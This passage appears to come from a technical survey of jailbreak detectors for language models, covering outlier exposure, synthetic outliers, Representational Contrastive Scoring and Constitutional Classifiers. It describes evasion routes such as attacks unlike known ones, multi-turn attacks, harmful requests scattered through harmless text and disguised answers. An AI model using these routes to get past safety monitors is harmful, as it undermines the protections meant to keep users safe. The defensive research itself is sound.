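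The ICML test is also adaptive and calibrated, and it returns both an anomaly score and features that locate the attack signal in activation space. On a dataset of Llama 3 jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests. Its features separated the jailbreaks into two groups, scaffolded prompts and direct ones, that lie along nearly perpendicular directions. The same division appears in benign data. These findings contradict the idea that a single direction in activation space governs refusal, and they suggest that a linear probe trained on one group could miss attacks from the other.

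Like a one-class detector, the test will react to changes in benign traffic as well as to attacks. A news event or a new product feature can bring thousands of similar harmless prompts, which form the kind of dense cluster that an adaptive test finds. Slower changes also matter, because the attacks in the example with 200,000 prompts raised the share of low p-values by only 0.2 percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues saw a much larger shift when they moved from curated instructions to real users' prompts. The operator therefore needs a reference set that closely matches current benign traffic, and someone must inspect the prompts behind each alarm to see whether they are attacks.

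## Training with known attacks as example outliers

Once someone confirms that an alarm was a real attack, a developer can use the prompts behind it as labelled training examples. In outlier exposure, the developer trains a detector to reject these examples, hoping it will also reject other kinds of attack. Unlike a one-class detector, which measures how far a prompt is from benign data, this detector measures whether the prompt is closer to the known attacks or to benign data. That comparison can be misleading when an unseen attack resembles neither.

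### The objective and what it learns

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, developed the method for classifiers that should recognise when an input belongs to none of their classes. Training minimises

(average of L(f(x), y) over normal inputs) + λ × (average of L_OE(f(x′)) over example outliers).

L is the classifier's usual loss on an input x with label y, and λ sets how much weight the outliers get. L_OE penalises confident predictions on an outlier x′. It is the cross-entropy between equal probabilities for all classes and the classifier's predicted probabilities. With ten classes, the penalty is about 4.2 if the classifier gives one class 91% and the others 1% each. It reaches its minimum, about 2.3, when every class gets 10%.

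The original results come from small, now dated networks. For a classifier of everyday photographs, training with a large collection of web images as example outliers reduced the false positive rate at 95% recall from 34.9% to 9.5%. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, training with sentences from Wikipedia as outliers reduced the false positive rate at 90% recall from 42.4% to 4.9%. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers, but nobody had designed them to evade the detector.

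In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, the variety of the training outliers mattered more than their quantity. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.785 with outliers from ten image classes, 0.851 with 30 classes and 0.853 with 50. This suggests that a few examples each of many attack methods would help more than thousands of copies of one exploit. If the outliers differ from normal data in some trivial way, the network learns that difference and little else. Text outliers worked much better after preprocessing made them more like the normal text. A jailbreak detector could similarly learn to recognize a prompt's source dataset, which Fomin found leaves a strong signal in activations.

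A jailbreak detector usually has only one benign class. A classifier with one class always gives it a probability of 1, so the penalty above has no effect. The natural alternative is to train a binary classifier to separate benign prompts from known attacks. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive what this classifier learns under ideal conditions. Let p_b(h) and p_a(h) be the probability densities of benign prompts and known attacks at activation h, and let π be the share of benign prompts in training. The best possible estimate that h is benign is

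π p_b(h) ÷ (π p_b(h) + (1 − π) p_a(h)).

This ranks activations in the same order as the ratio p_b(h)/p_a(h), for any value of π. If future attacks follow the same distribution as the known ones, no other ranking is better. A supervised probe trained on benign prompts and jailbreaks is therefore already a form of outlier exposure, and using that term only expresses the hope that the probe will generalise.

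Bitterwolf and colleagues also show that ranking inputs by benign density alone is equivalent to using this ratio with uniform noise as the outliers. A density-based one-class detector therefore behaves as if attacks were spread evenly over the space, the same assumption that underlies open-space risk. Training on known attacks replaces that assumption with real data, which helps only where new attacks resemble the known ones. Where both densities are close to zero, the training data barely constrain the classifier's output, so it depends on the classifier's form. A linear probe, for example, extends its boundary into these regions.

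### An attack on the far side

A one-dimensional example shows how badly this can go. Suppose a detector reads a single number x from the activations. Benign prompts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), and known attacks follow N(4, 1). The logarithm of the attack density divided by the benign density is

½x² − ½(x − 4)² = 4x − 8.

A typical known attack, at x = 4, scores 8, and the benign mean scores −8. A new attack at x = −4 scores −24, so the detector rates it as far more benign than the most typical benign prompt, although hardly any benign prompts have values that low. A one-class detector that measures distance from the benign mean gives the new attack a distance of 4 and flags it.

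Both thresholds in the next table give a 1% false positive rate. The ratio flags values above 2.33, and the one-class detector flags values more than 2.58 from zero.

| Inputs | Distribution | Flagged by the ratio | Flagged by the one-class distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar benign prompts | N(0, 1) | 1% | 1% |
| Known attacks | N(4, 1) | 95% | 92% |
| Unseen attacks | N(−4, 1) | Almost none | 92% |
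| Unfamiliar benign inputs | N(−4, 1) | Almost none | 92% |

Training on known attacks raises recall on them by three points and lowers recall on the unseen attacks by 92 points. But if the inputs at −4 are harmless, the ratio correctly accepts them, and the one-class detector wrongly flags nearly all of them. The inputs in the last two rows have the same distribution, so no detector that uses only x can classify both correctly. A developer has to guess whether new inputs on that side are more likely to be attacks or harmless.

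Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, studied this effect in neural networks. They compared detectors trained only on normal data with versions also trained on labelled anomalies. The extra training improved recall on some kinds of test anomaly and reduced it on others. They define relative scoring bias as the difference in recall between two detectors with the same target false positive rate. By this measure, the ratio in the table has 3 points higher recall than the one-class distance on known attacks and 92 points lower recall on unseen ones.

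They also prove how many examples are enough to estimate the bias accurately. The proof requires a representative sample of the anomalies that the detector will face, so a developer can't use it to predict how much training on known jailbreaks will reduce recall on unseen attacks.

One remedy is to add artificial outliers where there are no known attacks. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) adds them in low-density regions to prove a convergence guarantee. Another remedy is to keep both scores and respond to each differently. The system could refuse a prompt close to known attacks and send a prompt far from all known examples to a slower check. This limits the harm from a false alarm on an unfamiliar prompt, but a person or another system must still distinguish new attacks from harmless new prompts.

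### JailDAM on unfamiliar benign inputs

The false alarms in the table's last row also occur in practice. Hua, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, retested JailDAM, whose autoencoder trains only on safe inputs.

They first showed that JailDAM's own test is easy. They fitted a plain Mahalanobis distance to activations from layer 16 of LLaVA, a model that accepts images and text, using 414 benign inputs and no attacks. Its AUROC was 0.994, against 0.955 for JailDAM. The same distance reached 0.977 on vectors from FLAVA, an outside encoder, so the result doesn't depend on the target model's activations. The benign inputs all come from one benchmark, and they form a separate cluster from the attacks in a plot of the activations' two main directions of variation. A detector could therefore do well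 just by recognising that benchmark.

Hua and colleagues then trained JailDAM's autoencoder on 80% of the benign MM-Vet data. They first tested it on the remaining 20% and a set of attacks. In a second test, they added questions about medical images and instructions without an image, two kinds of harmless input that were absent from training.

| Test | AUROC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
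| Familiar benign inputs only | 0.913 | 0.949 | 0.976 |
| With unfamiliar benign inputs | 0.706 | 0.569 | 0.945 |

Precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, would have fallen somewhat even at the same false positive rate, because the second test contained more benign inputs. That difference does not explain the fall in AUROC. The average reconstruction error was 0.099 for familiar benign inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so JailDAM rated a typical radiology question as slightly more suspicious than a typical jailbreak. The text-only instructions had lower errors and were mistaken for attacks less often.

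### Representational Contrastive Scoring

Hua and colleagues' alternative, Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), uses the target model's activations to compare each input with both benign data and known attacks. Its three stages are choosing a layer, learning a projection and computing a score.

To choose the layer, they used 100 pairs of prompts that differ in little except whether they are harmful. One pair asks how to snipe bargains on a shopping site and how to snipe a person there. Because the two prompts share most of their wording, a layer that separates them is probably responding to harm and not to topic or style. Each layer gets three measurements from the last token's activation:

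- the width of the gap that a linear classifier can leave between the benign and malicious groups;
- the silhouette score, which for each prompt is (b − a) ÷ max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b its average distance to the other;
- the distance between the two group means, divided by the average distance within the groups.

RCS puts the three on a common scale and averages them. Across layers, this average correlated at more than 0.8 with detection performance. The best layers were 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32, and Hua and colleagues used layers 20 to 22 of Qwen2.5-VL's 28. The inputs do not have to be carefully matched pairs. With a mixed, unpaired collection of benign and malicious inputs, the top three layers for LLaVA were 16 to 18.

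The second stage is a small neural network, g, that reduces the activation from about 4,000 entries to 256. Its training loss has two parts. The first pulls inputs from the same dataset together and pushes inputs from different datasets apart, up to a margin. The second is

max(0, m − ‖μ_benign − μ_malicious‖),

which pushes the mean of all benign inputs away from the mean of all malicious ones until they are at least m apart. Hua and colleagues give the second part five times the weight of the first. Removing either part lowered AUROC on LLaVA by at least six points. The first part deliberately teaches the network to recognise source datasets, the very signal that inflated scores in Fomin's study. Hua and colleagues argue that keeping the structure of varied benign data makes malicious inputs stand out more. Only a test on datasets absent from training can show whether that is true, which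 is how they tested it.

The third stage offers two scores, both of which rise with suspicion. Mahalanobis Contrastive Detection (MCD) fits a Gaussian to each training dataset, with shrinkage where data are scarce, and computes

(distance to the nearest benign dataset) − (distance to the nearest malicious dataset).

K-nearest Contrastive Detection (KCD) rescales all vectors to length 1 and computes

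(distance to the 50th-nearest benign example) − (distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example).

Hua and colleagues present both as approximations to the log-likelihood ratio. The approximation is loose, but it still misses the same kind of attack as the ratio. In the one-dimensional example, MCD gives the attack at −4 a score of 4 − 8 = −4, the same score it gives the benign mean.

With more dimensions, whether the method flags a distant input depends on the input's direction. Suppose benign prompts centre on (0, 0) and known attacks on (4, 0), with the same round spread. Three new inputs at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (−10, 0) are all 10 units from the benign centre, but their scores are 4, about −0.8 and −4. With a threshold of zero, the method flags only the first. Ignoring distant inputs in other directions avoids false alarms on harmless new inputs, but it can also miss unseen attacks.

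### Results on the harder benchmark

The main test used 1,000 benign and 1,000 malicious inputs for training. The test inputs came from different datasets, including questions from blind people about their photographs and harmless questions that sound dangerous. The test also included an attack type absent from training, FigStep, which puts the harmful request in an image. The table gives averages over 20 runs for KCD and MCD, alongside two versions of JailDAM.

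| Detector | Source of features | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM, benign training only | CLIP encoder | 0.789 | 70.6% | 27.1% |
| JailDAM with malicious examples | CLIP encoder | 0.915 | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| KCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.977 | 94.1% | 10.1% |
| MCD | LLaVA, layer 16 | 0.986 | 97.2% | 15.2% |
| KCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.961 | 96.3% | 18.7% |
| MCD | Qwen2.5-VL, layer 22 | 0.981 | 98.2% | 24.2% |
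| KCD | InternVL3, layer 21 | 0.926 | 97.5% | 15.5% |
| MCD | InternVL3, layer 21 | 0.962 | 95.2% | 17.0% |

The two versions of JailDAM provide the cleanest evidence here for outlier exposure, because both use the same encoder and type of network. The second version adds an autoencoder trained on malicious inputs and scores each new input by the difference between the two autoencoders' reconstruction errors. Its AUROC was 12.6 points higher. Hua and colleagues describe both versions as taking CLIP vectors directly as input, without JailDAM's list of harmful concepts, so the comparison tests one-class training more than JailDAM itself.

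Moving from CLIP to the target model's activations brought a further gain, but the scoring method also changed. The learned projection accounts for part of the improvement. Without any projection, MCD had an AUROC of 0.950 on LLaVA and only 0.810 on InternVL3. The choice of token mattered more, since averaging the activations of all tokens instead of using the last one cut KCD's AUROC on LLaVA from 0.977 to 0.727.

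The false positive rates are far too high for a chat service, since even the best average, 10.1%, means flagging about one harmless request in ten. One reason is that Hua and colleagues chose the threshold to balance overall accuracy against recall and precision, not to keep false alarms rare. Another is that they chose it on data from the training sources, while the benign test inputs came from other sources. The rate also varied a lot between runs. For KCD on LLaVA, it was 1.7% in the best run, with a standard deviation of about six points across runs. Hua and colleagues attribute this variation to training a network with about a million parameters on 2,000 examples.

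Hua and colleagues suggest that an operator could calibrate the threshold for a false positive rate below 1%, and they expect the high AUROC to keep recall high. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 could still catch no attacks at a 1% false positive rate. They do not report recall at that rate.

The results nevertheless contain good evidence of transfer to a new attack type. Hua and colleagues give no separate score for FigStep, but the overall miss rate sets a lower limit. The test had 900 malicious inputs, including 150 FigStep attacks, and MCD on LLaVA missed 2.8% of the 900, or about 25. Even if every miss was a FigStep attack, the detector caught about 83% of them on average, though at a false positive rate of 15.2%. The training set included other attacks that use images, so FigStep partly resembled the known attacks. Some of the other malicious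 test inputs were plainly worded unsafe questions, and the training set also had many plain harmful requests.

### Updating after the first examples

In a second experiment, Hua and colleagues tested attacks that spread over several turns of a conversation, where each message looks harmless and the harmful aim emerges gradually. They used a test set of 100 multi-turn prompts and reported 11.2% accuracy when the detectors had trained on none of these attacks. With just 5 to 10 examples in training, accuracy rose sharply, while performance on the original test data held up. The pattern was the same for both scores on LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL.

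They explain the quick recovery with a bound on the number of examples needed to estimate where a new group of attacks lies:

n ≥ C × (r + 1)/ε² × ln(2K/δ).

Here r is the number of directions in which the group varies, ε is the tolerated error in the score, K is the number of attack groups, δ is the allowed probability of failure, and C is an unknown constant. With r = 2, ε = 0.5, K = 1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 44C. The bound supports the idea that a tightly clustered attack takes few examples to learn, but it did not predict the figure of 5 to 10 examples. Hua and colleagues inferred from the observed recovery that C was probably between 0.1 and 0.3.

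The bound applies to MCD, and KCD must have recovered in another way. KCD normally uses the distance to the 50th-nearest malicious example. With only five multi-turn attacks in the reference data, at least 45 of the 50 nearest malicious examples are older attacks, so the new ones can't reduce that distance much by themselves. If Hua and colleagues kept their usual setting of 50, most of KCD's improvement probably came from retraining the projection, which moved multi-turn attacks closer to the other malicious data. An operator who added the new examples to a stored list without retraining the projection might see much less benefit.

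Fast updating is valuable because most uses of a popular jailbreak come after its discovery. Updating also takes little compute here, because the projection is small and the target model doesn't change. Running the detector adds at most 5.5% to the time the model takes to process a prompt. But someone must find the first examples of a new attack, and a detector that misses about 89% of them will catch few. If reviewers check a random 1% of the prompts that the detector accepts, about 1,000 of the new attacks will get through, on average, before the reviewers have seen ten. The self-training that Piet and colleagues used wouldn't find them any sooner.

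The test examples came from the same dataset as the 5 to 10 training examples, so the experiment measures recall on further attacks of a type the detector has already seen. Improved recall on later attacks does little against an attacker who uses a method once or changes it after each success. Only detection in advance matters against that attacker, and the relevant figure is 11.2%.

### Do known attacks share a signal?

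Outlier exposure can detect never-seen attacks only if different attacks have something in common in activation space. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and ran the resulting prompts on five open models. An automated grader labelled each attempt a success if the model gave harmful output. The researchers then trained probes on the last token's activation, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed before the model answered.

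When the test included only methods from the training set, with equal numbers of successes and failures, accuracy was above 80% on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then held out each of the most successful methods in turn. The table shows the average accuracy of linear probes on the held-out methods.

| Model | Average accuracy | Share of held-out tests with accuracy above 80% |
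|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 36% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 36% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 46% |

Two kinds of nonlinear probe did no better overall, averaging between 48% and 76%. Mistral's Ministral was the exception for every type of probe. It was also by far the easiest model to jailbreak, and Kirch and colleagues describe it as lacking safety fine-tuning. They conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt, but acknowledge that their probes may have missed a universal feature.

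The lowest accuracies probably exaggerate the probes' failure. The training data contained equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, but the held-out sets seem to contain every attempt with a method, without balancing the two. On Gemma, even the strongest method worked only about 35% of the time. A probe that predicted success for all of that method's attempts would be about 35% accurate, which is worse than chance, even if its scores ranked the attempts perfectly. AUROC would have shown whether the probes lacked a useful signal or just had a badly placed threshold.

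More importantly, every prompt in the study was an attempt to get harmful output, and the probes had to pick out the attempts that worked. A jailbreak detector has a different task, which is to tell attempts from harmless prompts. All 35 methods could share a clear signal of harmful content that identifies them as attacks but doesn't predict which will succeed. The study is therefore good evidence against a simple, universal signal of success, but only weak evidence against a shared signal of attack.

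Part of the study by Kirch and colleagues suggests that some features are shared between jailbreaks and harmful requests without them. They used a nonlinear probe trained on jailbreaks to guide changes to models' activations while the models answered 100 plainly worded harmful requests. Pushing activations towards predicted jailbreak success raised the average rate of harmful compliance from 21% to 41%, and pushing them the other way lowered it to about 5%.

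The evidence on detection itself is mixed but more favourable. MCD must have caught most FigStep attacks without having trained on any. The probe that Tehabsim and colleagues trained only on plain harmful requests and benign prompts caught about two-thirds of attacks on Llama-3. Both results suggest that much of the signal that transfers to new attacks comes from the harmful request, which many attacks leave visible in the activations. However, the probe caught no SAA attacks, and RCS missed most multi-turn ones. An average over attack types hides such failures, which matter because an attacker needs only one type that works.

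Farzam and colleagues propose that attacks which reword a harmful request share a different signal, which lies in their framing. In their account, a language model's response depends on a weighted sum of the benefits and penalties of answering, and the framing sets the weights. For example, if answering a request has a benefit of 5 for helpfulness and a penalty of 8 for harm, equal weights of 1 give a total of −3, and the model refuses. If a fictional setting halves the weight on harm, the total becomes +1, and the model complies although the request hasn't changed. If many attacks work this way, training a detector on some of them could teach it to recognise others. The idea applies to fluent rewordings of a fixed request, so it gives no reason to expect that training on them would help detect optimised strings of near-gibberish.

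## Making synthetic outliers, and how they mislead

If all known attacks lie on one side of the benign data, a detector trained on them can classify anything on the other side as benign. A developer can try to cover these gaps with synthetic outliers, created as text or as points in feature space, but whether they help depends on where they lie in that space.

### Why artificial outliers can help

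Return to the one-dimensional example, in which benign prompts follow N(0, 1), known attacks centre on 4 and unseen attacks on −4. Instead of using the known attacks, train a classifier to separate benign prompts from an equal number of points drawn uniformly between −10 and 10. The density of these outliers is 1/20, or 0.05, throughout that range. The ideal classifier accepts x wherever the benign density is higher:

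(1/√(2π)) e^(−x²/2) > 0.05.

Within the range, this holds when x is between about −2.04 and 2.04. The classifier flags about 4% of benign prompts and 97.5% of the unseen attacks at −4. The classifier trained on attacks at 4 caught almost none of those attacks.

Uniform outliers thus turn the problem of finding where the benign density exceeds a fixed level into ordinary classification, which neural networks do well.

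The level depends on the range and number of outliers. If the range widens to ±100, the boundary moves out to 2.96. If the range stays at ±10 but outliers outnumber benign prompts ten to one, the ideal classifier flags everything in the range, because even the most typical benign value is then more likely to be an outlier. Setting the threshold on benign prompts afterwards corrects for both effects, but it can't help beyond ±10, where there are no outliers to train the classifier to flag anything.

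### Why uniform sampling fails in high dimensions

Suppose the benign data follow a standard Gaussian in 256 dimensions. Most points then lie about 16 units from the centre. Points drawn uniformly from the cube that runs from −10 to 10 in every coordinate lie about 92 units away, and rarely less than 84. A ball of radius 20 around the centre contains nearly all the benign data but only about one in 10¹⁵² of the uniform points.

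Any boundary between 20 and 80 would separate such training data almost perfectly, so the data do not determine which one the classifier learns. If it learns a boundary at 50, it will miss an attack at 30. More outliers would not solve the problem, because even with an unlimited supply, the ideal boundary would be at about 33, twice as far out as a typical benign prompt.

### Sampling near the edge of the benign data

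Two methods from computer vision place the outliers closer. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, assume that the features of each known class form a Gaussian cloud. Their method has three steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian to each class's features, with a separate mean for each class and one shared covariance matrix.
2. Draw 10,000 random points from each Gaussian and keep only the least likely one.
3. Train the network to give real features a low outlier score and the kept points a high one, while it continues to learn its ordinary task.

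The outlier score comes from the energy, −ln Σ e^(f_k), where f_k is the network's score for class k. The energy is low when at least one class score is high. VOS adds this training only for the last third of the run, because early features do not separate the classes well enough for the fitted Gaussians to be useful. In the 256-dimensional example, the least likely of 10,000 points would lie about 18.7 units from the centre, just beyond the benign data.

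Real features may not be Gaussian, so Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis*, developed a method, NPOS, that uses distances between examples instead:

1. Rescale every feature vector to length 1 and measure each training example's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.
2. Select the examples with the largest distances, which probably lie at the edge of the data.
3. Add random Gaussian noise to each selected example several times, to create candidate outliers around it.
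4. For each selected example, keep the candidate that is farthest from its own k-th nearest training example.
5. Train a small network to separate the kept points from real features.

This is a shortcut for an ideal procedure that draws points from the estimated benign density and keeps those where the density is below a chosen level. The best boundary between the kept points and the rest is the contour where the density equals that level. The target is the same as with uniform outliers, but these samples are close enough to the contour to locate it.

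The results for both methods come only from images. The table shows the share of outliers that each detector missed when its threshold accepted 95% of normal images, averaged over four test sets. VOS+ is a version of VOS that differs from NPOS only in how it makes outliers.

| Detector | Missed with 100 known classes | Missed with 1,000 known classes |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, no outliers | 17.9% | 42.2% |
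| VOS+ | 15.1% | 41.3% |
| NPOS | 5.8% | 37.9% |

NPOS has a large advantage with 100 classes but a small one with 1,000, where its average AUROC was 0.912, the same as VOS+'s. On two of the four test sets, the plain nearest-neighbour detector missed fewer outliers than NPOS did.

The gain also depends on how the network learns its features. Tao and colleagues trained theirs to pull each image towards the centre of its class. In a test with 100 classes, NPOS missed 17.9% of outliers when they used a standard classification loss instead. A jailbreak detector normally leaves the target model unchanged, so it can reshape activations only through an added projection, such as the one in RCS.

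### Attacks written by a language model

Synthetic outliers can also be text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains classifiers on attacks that a language model writes. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes queries for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic expands the set of examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Finally, it fine-tunes language models to classify prompts and answers, adding ordinary benign text to limit false positives.

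These examples are harmful by design, whereas the points that VOS and NPOS make are only unlikely. A classifier trained on these examples should therefore be less likely to flag an input just because it is unfamiliar. But the examples cover only attacks that the developer thought of or the model generated.

In automated tests, a model guarded by these classifiers refused more than 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on real users' conversations by 0.38 percentage points. The held-out attempts used techniques and text transformations that were absent from the training augmentations, which is evidence that the classifiers transfer to new exploits. But all the attempts targeted ten queries about chemical weapons, the subject of the constitution, so the payloads were of a familiar kind. Sharma and colleagues also chose the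 thresholds to maximise detection on their jailbreak dataset, within limits on false positives, which may have inflated the result.

Those classifiers read text, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used data from the same kind of pipeline to train a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe combines activations from all layers and scores every token of the prompt and the model's answer. In training, it averages scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm, and the loss gives most weight to the tokens with the highest averages. Each label covers a whole exchange, so without this weighting the probe would have to score the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as harmful.

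The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get harmful answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the threshold was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations. The probe did better than a small fine-tuned language model and almost as well as a larger one, and it used negligible compute.

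Many attacks fail even without a detector, so a success rate of 1.4% doesn't mean that the probe caught the other 98.6%. In a sample of earlier red-teaming prompts, Sharma and colleagues found that only about 14% got a harmful answer from a model with no classifiers. If the same were true here, the probe would have missed about a tenth of the attacks that would have worked without it. The training data may not have been wholly synthetic, because the wording implies that it included exchanges from attackers other than those in the test. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

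Cunningham and colleagues later put a probe in front of a text classifier to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of real traffic, and the combined system flagged 0.05%. In roughly 198,000 red-teaming attempts, attackers found one serious vulnerability. These figures describe the whole system, so they don't show how many attacks the probe would catch by itself.

### Outliers in the wrong place

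Outliers that are too far away leave a loose boundary, as the 256-dimensional example shows. Du and colleagues tested this with a network that detects objects in photographs. Gaussian noise outliers gave an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.887 for VOS. They suggest that noise is too easy to distinguish from real features to shape the boundary well. Training with real outlier images (outlier exposure) gave 0.902.

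Outliers inside the benign region do more damage, because they teach the detector to flag ordinary inputs. If the developer then sets the threshold on benign data, the false positive rate returns to its target, but recall falls. When Du and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to real features, AUROC was only 0.680, probably because many of the points still lay among normal ones. In a separate test, they let VOS keep up to ten of the least likely points per class instead of one, and AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.743, though not at every step.

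NPOS can have the same problem. Tao and colleagues found that too much noise makes the outliers overlap with real data and worsens detection. *OVOR* (2024), which uses NPOS to help an image classifier learn new classes over time, notes that the generated outliers can lie among the training samples. Choosing the farthest candidate doesn't prevent this if every candidate lands in a benign region.

The evidence from text is less direct. Sharma and colleagues left automatically generated attacks out of one training set because the supposedly benign examples that came with them were too similar to harmful ones. The resulting classifiers still flagged 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, but only 1.5% of those in the easier MMLU. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer at the same level of robustness, so the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry may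 explain these false positives more than misplaced training examples do.

Synthetic outliers that fall on only one side of the training data leave the other sides open, just as real attacks do. The closest evidence comes from later red-teaming of Anthropic's text classifiers, where Cunningham and colleagues report two kinds of attack that got through. One scatters pieces of a harmful request through a longer harmless text, and the other has the model disguise its answer so that it looks innocent without the prompt. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries.

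Besides gaps in the synthetic data, another possible explanation is that one of the two classifiers saw only the model's answer, so no training data could have taught it to interpret a disguise explained in the prompt. A single classifier trained in the usual way, but shown the prompt and answer together, had two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. The earlier rate would predict about four, with two or fewer occurring by chance about a fifth of the time. These numbers are too small to show how much the change helped.

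### Outliers that are the wrong kind of thing

A point in activation space may not correspond to any prompt. Du and colleagues could not show their outliers as images, because the points exist only in feature space. A detector trained on such outliers could learn to tell real activations from ones that no prompt can produce. Suppose every prompt, benign or malicious, produces a zero in one entry of the activation, while synthetic outliers have random values there. A detector that uses only that entry will separate its training data perfectly but catch no attacks.

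VOS improved detection of real unfamiliar objects, so it must have learned more than this. But that result covers only image features, and more of a language model's activation space may be unreachable from any input. Writing the outliers as text avoids unreachable points, because running any text through the model produces a real activation.

If a language model writes the attacks and people write the benign prompts, a classifier can learn to recognise the model's style. It would then miss attacks written by people and flag harmless prompts written by machines. Sharma and colleagues reduce this risk by generating harmless examples as well as harmful ones. Adding the synthetic harmless examples to a fixed pool of benign data improved robustness by more than 40%. They attribute this to a clearer boundary between harmful and harmless topics. Removing the style cue could also have helped, and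 the experiment can't separate the two effects.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (Abbas, Azmat and colleagues, 2025) compared outliers written by Llama 3 70B with real ones. The detectors were fine-tuned from the smaller Llama-2 13B and took text as input. The table shows the share of real outliers the detectors missed when the threshold accepted 95% of familiar inputs.

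| Familiar inputs | Outliers in the test | Missed after training on real outliers | Missed after training on synthetic outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online comments | Mathematics problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | Programming problems | 0% | 0% |
| Online comments | ToxiGen, another toxicity dataset | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Mathematics problems | 0.2% | 0% |
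| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Two other categories of harm | 22.0% | 55.8% |
| Exchanges about unethical behaviour | Two further categories of harm | 50.6% | 66.4% |

The detectors trained on synthetic outliers caught every real mathematics and programming problem, so they had not simply learned the generator's style. They did much worse on outliers close to the familiar data. Style may explain part of that gap, or the generator may have failed to capture subtle differences between categories. Unseen jailbreaks may well resemble these harder cases, since many are fluent prompts on ordinary-looking subjects. Abbas and colleagues also tailored the generation prompt to each task, so the test doesn't cover kinds of outlier that nobody foresaw.

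The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 also provides some evidence against a pure style shortcut, because people wrote the attacks used to test it. That evidence would be stronger if all its training attacks had been synthetic.

### A bound for synthetic outliers

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Bounds for Open-Set Learning*, ask when training on artificial unknowns guarantees good performance on real ones. The artificial data, which they call the auxiliary domain Q, must match the real data P on the known classes, give any point the same label as P, and give some probability to every region where real inputs can fall. If a language model generates the artificial data and never writes a certain kind of attack, Q may violate the last condition.

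The risk R of a detector h is (1 − α) times its average error on known classes plus α times its average error on unknown ones, where α sets how much the unknown classes count. The theorem limits the difference between the risk on real data and the risk on auxiliary data:

|R_P(h) − R_Q(h)| ≤ α d(h) + αΛ.

Λ is the lowest total error that any available detector achieves on the real and artificial unknowns, ignoring the known classes. It is zero if one of the available detectors flags everything. The important term is therefore d(h), which measures how differently h behaves on the two kinds of unknown. Each other available detector disagrees with h at some rate on real unknowns and at some rate on artificial ones, and d(h) is the largest difference between those two rates for any detector.

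For example, suppose benign values lie between −2 and 2, and the artificial unknowns are uniform over the rest of the range from −10 to 10. A detector that accepts everything between −3 and 3 misses 2/16, or 12.5%, of the artificial unknowns. If all real attacks fall between 2 and 3, it misses all of them. Comparing this detector with one that flags everything shows that d(h) is at least 0.875. With α at 0.5, the detector's risk is about 0.06 on the auxiliary data and 0.5 on the real data.

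Larger samples do not reduce d(h). A further theorem adds a finite-sample error that can shrink towards zero as the samples grow, but the terms in d(h) and Λ remain. A developer can't estimate d(h) without examples of the real attacks.

Fang and colleagues remove both terms by making a stronger assumption, that some available detector perfectly separates known from unknown inputs everywhere in the space. The detector that does best on the auxiliary data then also does best on real data, whatever the distribution of real unknowns. In the example, it would learn to accept exactly the values from −2 to 2, so it would no longer accept the attacks between 2 and 3. Under further technical conditions, the error from finite samples shrinks at close to 1/√n, so four times as much data roughly halves it.

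Jailbreaks may violate that assumption, because an attack and a harmless prompt could produce the same activation. Fang and colleagues list what happens without the assumption as an open problem.

The AOSR algorithm draws points uniformly from a trained network's feature space, three times as many as there are training examples. It then estimates which points lie away from the known data and trains a classifier to label those as unknown. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, accuracy approached 100% with 15,000 examples, in line with the predicted rate. But the unknown test points were also drawn uniformly, so the result is little evidence about d(h).

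The other experiments, which used images, show that the best weight for artificial unknowns can depend on what the real unknowns are. With handwritten digits as the known classes, raising this weight at first improved results when the real unknowns were letters, but worsened them when the unknowns were random noise. A developer who tunes the weight on known attacks may therefore choose the wrong value for an unseen one.

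## A controlled test on failures kept out of training

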